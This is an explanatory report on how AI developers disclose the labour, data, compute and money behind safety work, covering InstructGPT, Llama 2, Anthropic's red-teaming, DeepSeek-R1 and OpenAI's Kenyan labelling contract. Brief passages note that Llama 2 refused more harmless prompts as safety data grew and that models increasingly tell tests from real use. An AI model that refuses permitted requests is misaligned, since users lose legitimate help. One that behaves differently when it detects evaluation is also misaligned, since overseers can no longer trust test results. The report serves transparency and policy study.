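# Comparable disclosure of the effort AI developers spend on making language models safe

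## What counts as safety effort and what a comparable disclosure is

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also try to make them less likely to do harmful things, such as helping someone build a weapon or encouraging a distressed user towards suicide. A developer's safety effort is the labour, data, computing power, money and time it puts into this work. Developers publish a good deal about how their models behave in safety tests but much less about this effort.

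A hospital choosing a chatbot, a regulator drafting a rule or a researcher studying the industry may want to know which of two developers worked harder on safety, but usually cannot find out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models. The experts accept that some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Outside graders mostly work with what is visible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. No indicator's title mentions staff numbers, computing power or money, although the institute's survey of companies includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams.

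### Where safety work enters

A developer starts by collecting text, mostly from the internet, and cleaning it. Safety work can begin here, with the removal of material the model should not learn. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a filter intended to produce a model that knew little about biological threats. A program first checked every document against a list of keywords, and 91.58 per cent of the documents for the main training run passed without further review. A small language model, trained on 198,184 documents labelled by experts or by another language model, could then judge the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this step and removed every document the keyword list had caught. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours.

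The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from the cleaned text. This takes weeks or months and, for leading models, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can mix examples of safe behaviour into the text or label toxic passages, as *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes. The people who write the examples and label the passages are clearly doing safety work. It is less clear whether the use of the chips should count, since the training run would have happened anyway. One developer might count the share of the run that processed the safety examples, while another might count none of it.

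Researchers also disagree about whether heavy filtering is wise. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite work arguing that a model is easier to steer away from toxic text later if it has already seen some. A developer that filters little may therefore have chosen another safety method, so a low filtering figure is weak evidence of neglect.

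Post-training is the training that follows, and it shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer commonly trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then trains the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Many of the datasets assume a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers A is

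1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent.

The *International AI Safety Report* classes post-training as highly labour-intensive and moderately compute-intensive, though machine-generated data is reducing the labour. The size of the workforce varies widely. Peking University hired 28 annotators to build a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, while more than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, a public collection of training dialogues, according to Ziems and colleagues. The volunteer project is hundreds of times larger by headcount, but the Peking University project may have spent more on wages. Some developers have also given part of the work of judging answers to models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers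 according to written principles. A company that adopts this method will report fewer hours of human labour and more computing power, even if its commitment to safety hasn't changed.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the weakness. The attackers may be subject specialists, crowdworkers or other language models, and their brief may range from finding anything harmful to testing for one national security risk. Companies often don't disclose the details. Evaluation is more standardised. The developer runs the model through fixed sets of questions or tasks and scores the results. Specialists may spend months writing a test, after which each run mainly requires computing power. Both red-teaming and evaluation take calendar time before a release, and they are hard to separate from post-training because developers typically alternate between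 training and testing until the model meets their specification.

Safety work continues after release. Separate guardrail models screen what users type and what the main model answers, staff investigate misuse, and some companies pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Screening costs rise with use, so a popular chatbot will cost more to screen than an obscure one with identical safeguards.

### Effort figures and outcome figures

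An effort figure is a published number for some part of what went into safety work, and an outcome figure is one for how the model behaves. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports both. Its effort figure is an estimate that the classifier in its filter used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. Its outcome figure is that the filtered models resisted attackers' attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text related to biological threats.

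The pairing also shows why nobody should rank developers by effort alone. This filter took little effort, yet it resisted that kind of attack more than ten times as well as the post-training methods the researchers compared it with, so a developer could put far more effort into a worse defence. The protection was incomplete, though, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

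Effort figures are useful even though outcomes are what matter, partly because outcome figures are less reliable than they look. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and behaviour in real use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from actual deployment. A good score is weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test, so evidence about the work behind the score becomes more useful. Effort figures also help answer questions that test scores cannot settle, such as whether a company cut its testing time to meet a launch date. They can also inform decisions about safeguards. A regulator who knows that a filter used less than one per cent of training computation, at least for a model of modest size, can better judge a company's claim that it cannot afford filtering.

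### Four conditions for comparison

Disclosures of effort are comparable when developers report the same items in the same units, using the same rules for what counts, and outsiders can check the numbers.

To be comparable, disclosures must cover the same items. If one company publishes its hours of red-teaming and another publishes the number of people who ranked answers, a reader can't use those figures to compare their safety efforts.

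The choice of unit can also make disclosures hard to compare. Counting hours treats a virologist's time and a crowdworker's as equal, and converting hours to money brings in wage differences between countries. A percentage depends on its denominator. The compute used by the *Deep Ignorance* classifier depends on how much text it must read, whereas training compute grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model. If a developer applied the same filter to the same text for a model ten times as large, the filter's share of training compute would fall from 0.83 per cent to about 0.08 per cent, although the filtering work would be the same. A useful disclosure would give the absolute amount as well as the share.

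The counting boundary determines which activities count toward a figure, and it probably gives developers the most room to make their safety effort look large. Suppose a company has 20 people studying how to keep future models under control, 30 running safety tests and 150 working on post-training. Its safety staff could be reported as 20, 50 or 200, depending on the boundary. The post-training staff can arguably be included because RLHF, a post-training method, makes models more helpful and less harmful in the same process, and there is no obvious way to divide annotators' time between the two.

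Computing power has the same problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model in which a company divides its chips among customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. The model treats the two kinds of research as separate, but Gan acknowledges that they are hard to tell apart in practice and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. Gan also quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Any promised share of computing power, such as the fifth that OpenAI pledged in 2023, therefore depends on what counts as safety work.

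Even a complete set of figures may be wrong. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published test results, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous evaluation, when completeness shows only that they filled in the form. The same is true of figures on safety effort. To check them, someone outside the company would need access to payroll records, contractors' invoices or logs of chip use.

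Companies should be able to collect many of the raw numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power and the share of spending that goes to capital among the metrics that companies could track fairly easily. It also recommends that governments consider collecting the figures on computing power and capital in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Confidential collection would make the figures easier to check and might persuade companies that fear exposing their plans to take part. But it would do little to help a hospital choose between two chatbots, because the hospital couldn't see the figures.

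These conditions overlap with principles that accountants and sustainability specialists already use. In a September article, *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) urge AI companies to adopt several of them. They define comparability as using standard topics and formats, so that readers can follow a company over time and compare it with others. Consistency means keeping the same methods, reporting boundaries and categories from year to year. Consistency alone does not make companies comparable, because each can keep the same boundary every year but draw it in a different place from its rivals. They also ask for timeliness, which means publishing on a predictable schedule so that readers have the information when they make a decision. An effort figure published a year after a model's release is of little use to a buyer. Wallace works at Partnership on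 AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, and Allison-Hope consults for it. The article promotes the organisation's draft guidance on disclosure.

### The documents and their readers

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a company should first identify who will read a report and what those readers have to decide. The public learns about safety mainly through four kinds of document. The entries below for system cards and filings draw on an annex to Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), the July draft that the article promotes.

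| Document | Main readers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Other researchers | Whether to trust a method, repeat it or build on it |
| Model card | Software developers and organisations considering a model | Which model suits a task, and where not to use it |
| System card | Regulators, business customers, insurers, safety researchers | Whether the tests and safeguards are adequate for a given use |
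| Regulatory filing | Investors or government officials, depending on the law | Whether to invest, or whether the company complies |

Research papers are a natural place to report effort, because a reader who wants to repeat an experiment has to know what it takes. Model cards began with a different purpose. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model, and they presented it at a conference in January 2019. They had much smaller systems in mind, and their worked examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments. The card has nine sections, from basic details and intended use to caveats. Its central part is test results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, so that a buyer can see whether a model fails some people more than others.

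Mitchell and colleagues hoped that standard model cards would let people compare models before choosing one. But the format developers inherited focuses on outcomes, and none of its nine sections covers hours of work, computing power or cost. The researchers left annotators' pay and instructions to separate dataset documentation, and said that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

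The system card grew out of the model card, and some companies still use the older name. A developer publishes it with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and it can also cover the filters and tools around the model. Neither name guarantees the same contents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90 per cent of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half. For models that anyone can download, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a model's popularity explained less than one per cent of the variation in how thoroughly its developer documented it.

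Regulatory filings include the reports that AI laws require and the documents that companies prepare for investors. Anthropic's S-1, the form a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, became available in October 2026. In it, the company disclosed plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing power (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Investors need that total to judge future profits, while a safety researcher would care more about how the company divides it. The audience can also affect a filing's tone. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the company wanted to sound like a normal business and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

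Partnership on AI's draft suggests that companies consider including in reports of this kind the "resources (people, budget, and time)" they devote to assessing, managing and disclosing the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI. This is close to asking for effort figures, but the draft sets no units, and the total could include the staff who write the disclosures. The draft's suggested metrics include incident reports, audit results and other measures of performance, but not these resources. Partnership on AI acknowledges that metrics for AI are at an early stage and that many impacts are hard to measure numerically.

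The draft is also voluntary, and it relies on materiality, the accounting principle that a company should report what could influence its readers' decisions and leave out the rest. Each company decides for itself what is material, so one may publish the size of its safety team while a competitor omits it, and both will have followed the recommendations.

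## Research papers that counted the work: InstructGPT, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1

A few research papers have given specific figures for the people, data and computing power behind a model's post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one in 2022, and Meta followed in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek added figures in 2025, after a scientific journal sent its paper to reviewers. Newer models have since replaced those of 2022 and 2023, so the early figures don't indicate what those companies do today. They do show how much a developer can publish, and how hard it is to compare developers even when the figures are detailed.

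### Labellers and their judgements

InstructGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers by quality and wrote their own answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for about 75 per cent agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. It also wanted a team that could recognise many kinds of offensive speech but could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

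The InstructGPT researchers gave exact sizes for three training sets. The supervised fine-tuning set had 12,725 prompts with answers written by contractors. The reward model set had 33,207 prompts, and a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each. The reinforcement learning set had 31,144 prompts from customers and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

Even an exact count can be only a rough measure of labour. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into multiple fine-tuning prompts by choosing different examples each time, so the 12,725 prompts probably took fewer than 12,725 separate pieces of writing.

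Ouyang and colleagues also reported computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days. Reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6 per cent of the 3,640 used in the original training of GPT-3. These figures leave out experimental runs and the contractors' wages. The researchers included both in a total cost that they described only as a fraction of GPT-3's.

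How much of this work counts as safety effort is debatable. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Of the reward-model prompts, 6.9 per cent were labelled as sensitive content. The finished model usually obeyed harmful instructions, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. A strict definition of safety effort would exclude most of the contractors' work, but excluding all of it would miss some gains. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a text, and wrote about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful.

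Meta published similar counts for the chat version of Llama 2, a model that anyone could download. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 27,540 written examples for supervised fine-tuning and 1,418,091 comparisons in which an annotator chose the better of two answers. Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, with different instructions, and trained a reward model for each. For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer, then chose the safer of the two replies.

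Meta had millions of written examples available from other sources for Llama 2, but its researchers got better results when they set these aside and used a smaller number of careful ones from their own vendors. They also found that the choice of vendor could make a marked difference to the finished model. A company that reported ten times as many examples could therefore have used worse ones. For safety, the researchers stopped after a few thousand written demonstrations, because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote.

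The amount of safety data a model needs also depends on earlier choices. Meta deliberately left toxic material in the pre-training text, partly because it had seen that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. This supports the argument, cited by Ziems and colleagues, that some exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to steer. A low count of safety examples may therefore reflect a decision made months earlier, during data cleaning.

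### Attacks and attackers

Anthropic's early red-teaming relied on crowdworkers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, reported that 324 workers in the United States made 38,961 attacks. An attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which a worker tried to make an AI assistant behave badly. The worker chose the more harmful of two possible replies at each turn and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end.

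Anthropic also used those choices to train a reward model for harmlessness, which helped make its assistants safer. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted a single version of the assistant because Anthropic needed the resulting comparisons for training. A company filling in a form with separate boxes for testing and training data could put this work in either or both.

The number of workers is a poor guide to how much work they did. About 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30.

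Ganguli and colleagues described the task in enough detail for a reader to convert the number of attacks into hours and dollars. Workers did the attacks in sets of five and could finish at least two sets an hour, so the work took at most about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Most workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 a set, which suggests a total of about $58,000 to $74,000. This is only an estimate, because a few workers were paid hourly, and it excludes the salaries of the researchers who designed the study and analysed the results. Few published effort figures allow even a rough estimate like this. Anthropic also released the attacks, so anyone can check the count.

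Meta's red team for Llama 2 was about the same size, with more than 350 people, but had a different make-up of employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Its members included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights, and they worked in several rounds over a number of months. In describing this work, Touvron and colleagues did not give the total number of hours or attacks, but they did report the average number of prompts per person per hour that drew a harmful response. For the smallest model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining.

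This rate combines an outcome with the effort behind it, which makes it more informative than either number alone. A report that attackers found ten weaknesses means little until the reader knows how long they spent looking. Two developers could in principle publish comparable rates, though they would need attackers of similar skill and an agreed definition of a harmful response.

Meta also trained a version of Llama 2 with 34 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but held it back when it released the others. It said it had not had enough time to red-team the model sufficiently.

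### What more safety data bought

Touvron and colleagues at Meta also tested how the amount of safety data affected the model. They trained six versions of the same pre-trained model, each on about 900,000 samples of helpfulness data. They added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the safety data, which totalled about 100,000 samples. They then scored each version's answers with the two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

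Safety scores rose substantially as the amount of data grew, and the worst answers gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed about the same. The researchers suspected this was because they already had plenty of helpfulness data, so a developer with less of it might face a harder trade-off.

The versions with more safety data also refused more legitimate requests, which the average did not reflect. Even with all the safety data, the model refused only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary prompts. Refusals were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

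The experiment's main weakness is its judge, a safety reward model that Meta had trained on its own safety comparisons. The test therefore partly measured whether the chat model had learned the same preferences as the judge. On Meta's safety test set, the judge's choices matched those of human annotators on 64.5 per cent of pairs. Agreement rose to 94.3 per cent where annotators considered one answer significantly better, so the judge was probably reliable about the worst answers but much less so about fine distinctions. Human raters assessed the finished Llama 2 models on about 2,000 hostile prompts, but that evaluation compared them with other companies' models.

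Even so, an effort figure is hard to interpret without this kind of result. A reader who learns only that a company used 100,000 safety samples cannot tell whether 10,000 would have done nearly as well. A curve of safety against data would help answer that, and it would show a regulator roughly what requiring more work might achieve.

### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that the main fine-tuning data consisted of about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of other tasks, such as writing and translation. In one short passage on harmlessness, the company explained that a late stage of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful, and that the harmlessness check covered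 the reasoning as well as the final answer. The passage did not include the number of safety examples, and none of the benchmarks in the preprint tested whether R1 would refuse a dangerous request.

DeepSeek did report in the preprint that "safety RL" led R1 to refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. The model scored 63.7 per cent, and DeepSeek said it could have scored more than 70 per cent without that training. The company did not specify which questions R1 refused, so readers could not tell what it counted as safety. It also did not link the refusals to a quantity of data, whereas Meta's experiment had linked a rise in unnecessary refusals to a known quantity.

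Nature published a revised version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper in September 2025. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to reviewers' comments by describing the model in less human terms and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it was trained on and its safety.

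The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety report of about ten pages. The report describes DeepSeek's system for controlling risk and gives results on standard safety benchmarks and on one of the company's own. It also includes tests in several languages and tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The supplement also adds a much longer description of the training data and a section on training cost.

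CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that this cost was about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. DeepSeek had not previously disclosed the figure for R1. It can't serve as a safety budget, because it covers R1's training as a whole and the supplement lists it among the technical settings, apart from the safety report. The safety report adds mostly figures on outcomes.

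Peer review is the most likely reason for at least some of these additions, since the preprint lacked them and the company made changes in response to reviewers' comments. But R1 also attracted enormous attention in the months between the two versions, much of it focused on how cheaply DeepSeek had trained the model, so the company might have published a cost without any reviewer asking.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, called the process "a very welcome precedent". He argued that unless developers routinely share much of how they made a system, it is very hard to judge whether it poses risks. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a site run by Nature's publisher, objects that the safety evaluations were limited and questions the review process. It calls for compulsory, structured documentation of data and for independent audits.

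The criticism has some merit, because reviewers can ask a company for a number but do not normally inspect its payroll or chip logs. Review also took a long time. People had downloaded R1 more than 10.9 million times by the time the Nature paper appeared, so many had decided to use the model before the safety report came out.

### The figures side by side

The table sets out the main figures with the unit behind each one.

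| Source | Published figure | One unit is | Safety work only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors | A person who passed the screening test | No |
| | 12,725 prompts | A prompt with a written answer | No |
| | 33,207 prompts | A prompt with four to nine ranked answers | No |
| | 31,144 prompts | A customer's prompt with no human label | No |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowdworkers | A person who made at least one attack | Yes |
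| | 38,961 attacks | A conversation, usually of one to four turns | Yes |
| Touvron and colleagues | 27,540 annotations | A prompt with a written answer | No |
| | 1,418,091 comparisons | A choice between two answers | No |
| | More than 350 red-teamers | An employee, contract worker or vendor's worker | Yes |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | About 800,000 samples | A training example, often written by a model | No |
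| Guo and colleagues | About $294,000 | A dollar of R1's training cost | No |

Adding these numbers together would be meaningless, and even the similar ones are hard to compare. OpenAI and Meta both collected human preferences for a reward model. If the unit is one task for one annotator, Meta collected about 43 times as many. But OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers at once, and a ranking of *n* answers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. If the unit is a pair, OpenAI collected between 199,000 and 1.2 million, and Meta collected only 1.2 to 7 times as many. Both counts are valid, but the number of tasks is probably closer to the hours people worked, and the number of pairs is closer to what the reward model learned from.

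The two red teams were even closer in headcount, with 324 people at Anthropic and just over 350 at Meta, but a crowdworker who made a handful of attacks counts the same as a cybersecurity specialist who took part for months. Hours would be a better unit, and Meta must have recorded them to calculate its rate of successful attacks.

OpenAI's 12,725 written examples and Meta's 27,540 come closest to a fair comparison, since each example pairs a prompt with an answer. Both sets mix safety with general helpfulness. OpenAI's total would also need adjusting, because its researchers made several prompts out of one instruction.

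Touvron and colleagues made comparison easier by listing Meta's comparisons beside several public datasets, all counted as pairs and with their average lengths. Anthropic's public data contained 122,387 pairs for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness. An average Meta example was about 800 tokens long, against about 150 for one of Anthropic's harmlessness examples. Safety work is still hard to compare because Meta's row combines helpfulness and safety, which Anthropic's data keeps separate. In Meta's experiment, safety made up about a tenth of the samples. If the same share held for all 1.4 million comparisons, Meta had around 140,000 on safety, about three times Anthropic's number for harmlessness.

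### Why the companies published

Scientific credit explains much of this disclosure. Researchers who present a new method have to describe what it takes, and the figures can also support their argument. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to claim that aligning a model, or training it to do what people intend, costs little compared with pre-training, and that spending more on it would help customers more than building a larger model. A low figure made their method look better, and DeepSeek's $294,000 did the same for its own. Meta benefited from a high figure, since its collection of comparisons was larger than any of the public datasets it listed. Companies seem to disclose effort when the figure flatters them, whether their claim calls for a large one or a small one. This is a poor basis for comparable disclosure, which would have to include unflattering figures too.

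Anthropic gave a different reason for publishing its instructions, methods and doubts. Ganguli and colleagues hoped developers would agree on shared norms and technical standards for red-teaming. They had often been unsure how to proceed, even after reading earlier work, and had interviewed specialists in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

Meta described its safety work in detail because it was releasing Llama 2 with open weights, which let anyone download and run the model. Touvron and colleagues complained that companies with closed products often did not explain how they tuned them, and that this held back alignment research. Meta also expected other developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before using Llama 2 in a product, so they needed to know what Meta had already done. However, developers that release a model's weights do not always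 disclose their safety effort. DeepSeek also made R1 available for download, but its preprint contained very little on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic published their detailed papers about models that they kept closed.

In all four cases, the company chose to publish. Peer review gives outsiders some leverage, because a journal can reject a paper that leaves out too much, but only over companies that want to publish in the journal. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* said that AI companies rarely open their models to outside scientists in this way, as DeepSeek did.

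The companies that wrote the early papers now generally disclose less about their safety effort. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their leading models, but these contain many test results and few effort figures. Meta's transparency score has fallen since Llama 2. Ouyang, Ganguli, Touvron and their colleagues gave more information about how many people labelled safety data, or how many hours they spent attacking a model, for models that are now obsolete than these companies generally give for current ones.

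## Data workers: OpenAI's contract with Sama and what followed

In 2022, the year OpenAI published its count of InstructGPT contractors, about three dozen people in Kenya were also labelling text for the company. A journalist, not OpenAI, made public how many there were, what they earned and what they had to read. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four workers.

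### Labelling text for a safety filter

GPT-3 had learned from text across the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Cleaning the training text by hand would have taken even hundreds of people decades, so OpenAI built a classifier to detect toxic text. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. OpenAI built this one into ChatGPT and also used the labelling work to help remove toxic material from training data.

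From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company that employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. The Kenyan workers formed three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was unclear, but the document that Perrigo saw contained no reply.

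OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total, at $12.50 an hour. Sama ended the work early, so OpenAI did not pay the full amount, and OpenAI later put the value of the contracts at about $150,000. At the agreed rate, those sums would cover 16,000 and 12,000 hours, or three to four times the rough estimate for Anthropic's red-teaming in 2022. But 36 people on nine-hour shifts would work 16,000 hours in about ten weeks, and the contracts were meant to last about a year. The teams may have done other work as well, or OpenAI may have paid for only some of their hours, but confirming either would require a record of hours.

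The number of passages labelled is also a poor guide to the hours worked. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages a shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. Labelling 10,000 passages would take nearly 1,300 hours at Sama's rate and 360 to 600 hours at the rates the workers gave.

### Pay, harm and the replies

Most of the workers were junior labellers who earned a basic salary of about $170 a month and a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. They could also earn commission for speed and accuracy. Perrigo calculated that they took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, and that the senior staff who checked their work could earn up to $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax but declined to say which jobs paid the most. It added that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders.

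Other reports gave different pay figures. Kantrowitz (2023), in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, put the pay at less than $1 an hour. That may be the basic salary alone, which comes to about $0.86 an hour over 22 nine-hour shifts. Workers told CBS News that jobs of this kind paid $1.50 to $2 before tax. Most of these figures could be true at once, because they differ in whether they include tax, bonuses and senior staff.

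How the wages look also depends on the benchmark. Perrigo compared them with the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour. In a statement that Condia quoted, Sama said it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage.

All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said counselling was unhelpful, and rare because managers wanted them to keep working. Sama replied that individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time.

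In July 2023, four former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama (Musau 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). Their petition described post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety, and complained that their temporary contracts had not properly explained the job. These accounts are serious evidence of harm, but they cannot show how common it was because they come from only a few members of a small workforce.

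OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. After the petition, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the work was challenging and said the company had its own "ethical and wellness standards" for annotators, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. OpenAI did not answer the petition's specific claims.

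Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI after a separate pilot project in February 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. For the pilot, Sama collected 1,400 sexual and violent images and charged OpenAI $787.50. A billing document listed some of the images as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, that there had been a miscommunication and that it had not opened them. Four workers said their managers blamed the cancellation on a TIME article, published in February 2022, about Sama's moderation of Facebook posts.

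### A supply chain that separates the facts

A developer that needs labelled data usually buys it from a vendor. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some vendors run online platforms, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone can pick up small tasks, while others, such as Scale and Surge, assemble a workforce for each client. A vendor may also subcontract work. Sama engaged about one per cent of its workforce through another company in India.

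The information needed to measure effort is split among the developer, the vendor and the workers. The developer has the invoice and the labelling instructions, and the vendor has the payroll and the record of hours. Workers know how fast they had to read and whether they could see a counsellor, but they may not know what the client paid, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from describing the work. In its reply to Perrigo, for example, OpenAI described what it had understood about counselling and exposure limits but offered no records of what Sama provided.

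OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing companies it uses, and Perrigo could not establish whether others had worked on the same filter, so the three dozen workers may be only part of the total. Google also uses several vendors. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces an investigation that found thousands of people rating and moderating the output of Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns. Google has also used Accenture and, in the past, Appen.

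The chain also affects who is held responsible for working conditions. When moderators of Facebook posts sued in Kenya, Meta argued that the court had no authority over a foreign company and that the workers were not its employees. A judge ruled in April 2023 that the court could hear the case, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### What a full disclosure would contain

The Sama project is small enough to show what a developer would have to report and how much remains unknown even after an unusually detailed investigation.

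| Item | What a developer would report | What the public knows about the Sama project |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Workers by task, seniority and employer | About three dozen, in three teams |
| Hours | Hours of labelling, checking, training and meetings | No total |
| Country | Where people did the work | Kenya |
| Pay | Take-home pay by role, and the vendor's price | $1.32 to $2 an hour (Perrigo) or $1.46 to $3.74 (Sama); the vendor's price was $12.50 |
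| Instructions | Definitions, examples and daily targets | Three subjects; the workers and Sama dispute the target |
| Protection | Limits on exposure, the right to refuse, use of counselling | Sama offered counselling; the workers dispute how easily they could use it |

Even a simple measure such as hours needs a definition of which activities count. Sama workers told Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that scores employers, that time spent correcting tasks, attending meetings and going to wellness sessions could go unpaid. A developer that added up paid hours would have missed this time. After Fairwork raised the problem, Sama changed its overtime policy to include these activities, so its recorded hours could have risen without anyone working longer.

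Partnership on AI (2022) published guidelines for developers who set up such projects. The organisation asks them to pay every worker above the local living wage, run a pilot first, choose suitable workers, provide verified instructions and set up regular channels of communication. It says that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped write the guidelines, tested them and adopted them across the laboratory. OpenAI belonged to Partnership on AI when Perrigo's article appeared, but in its reply to the petition it referred to its own standards. Others seem to have been slow to adopt the guidelines. Partnership on AI and BSR, a group that advises companies on social responsibility, found that good practice was "still nascent", according to CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn't Know About*.

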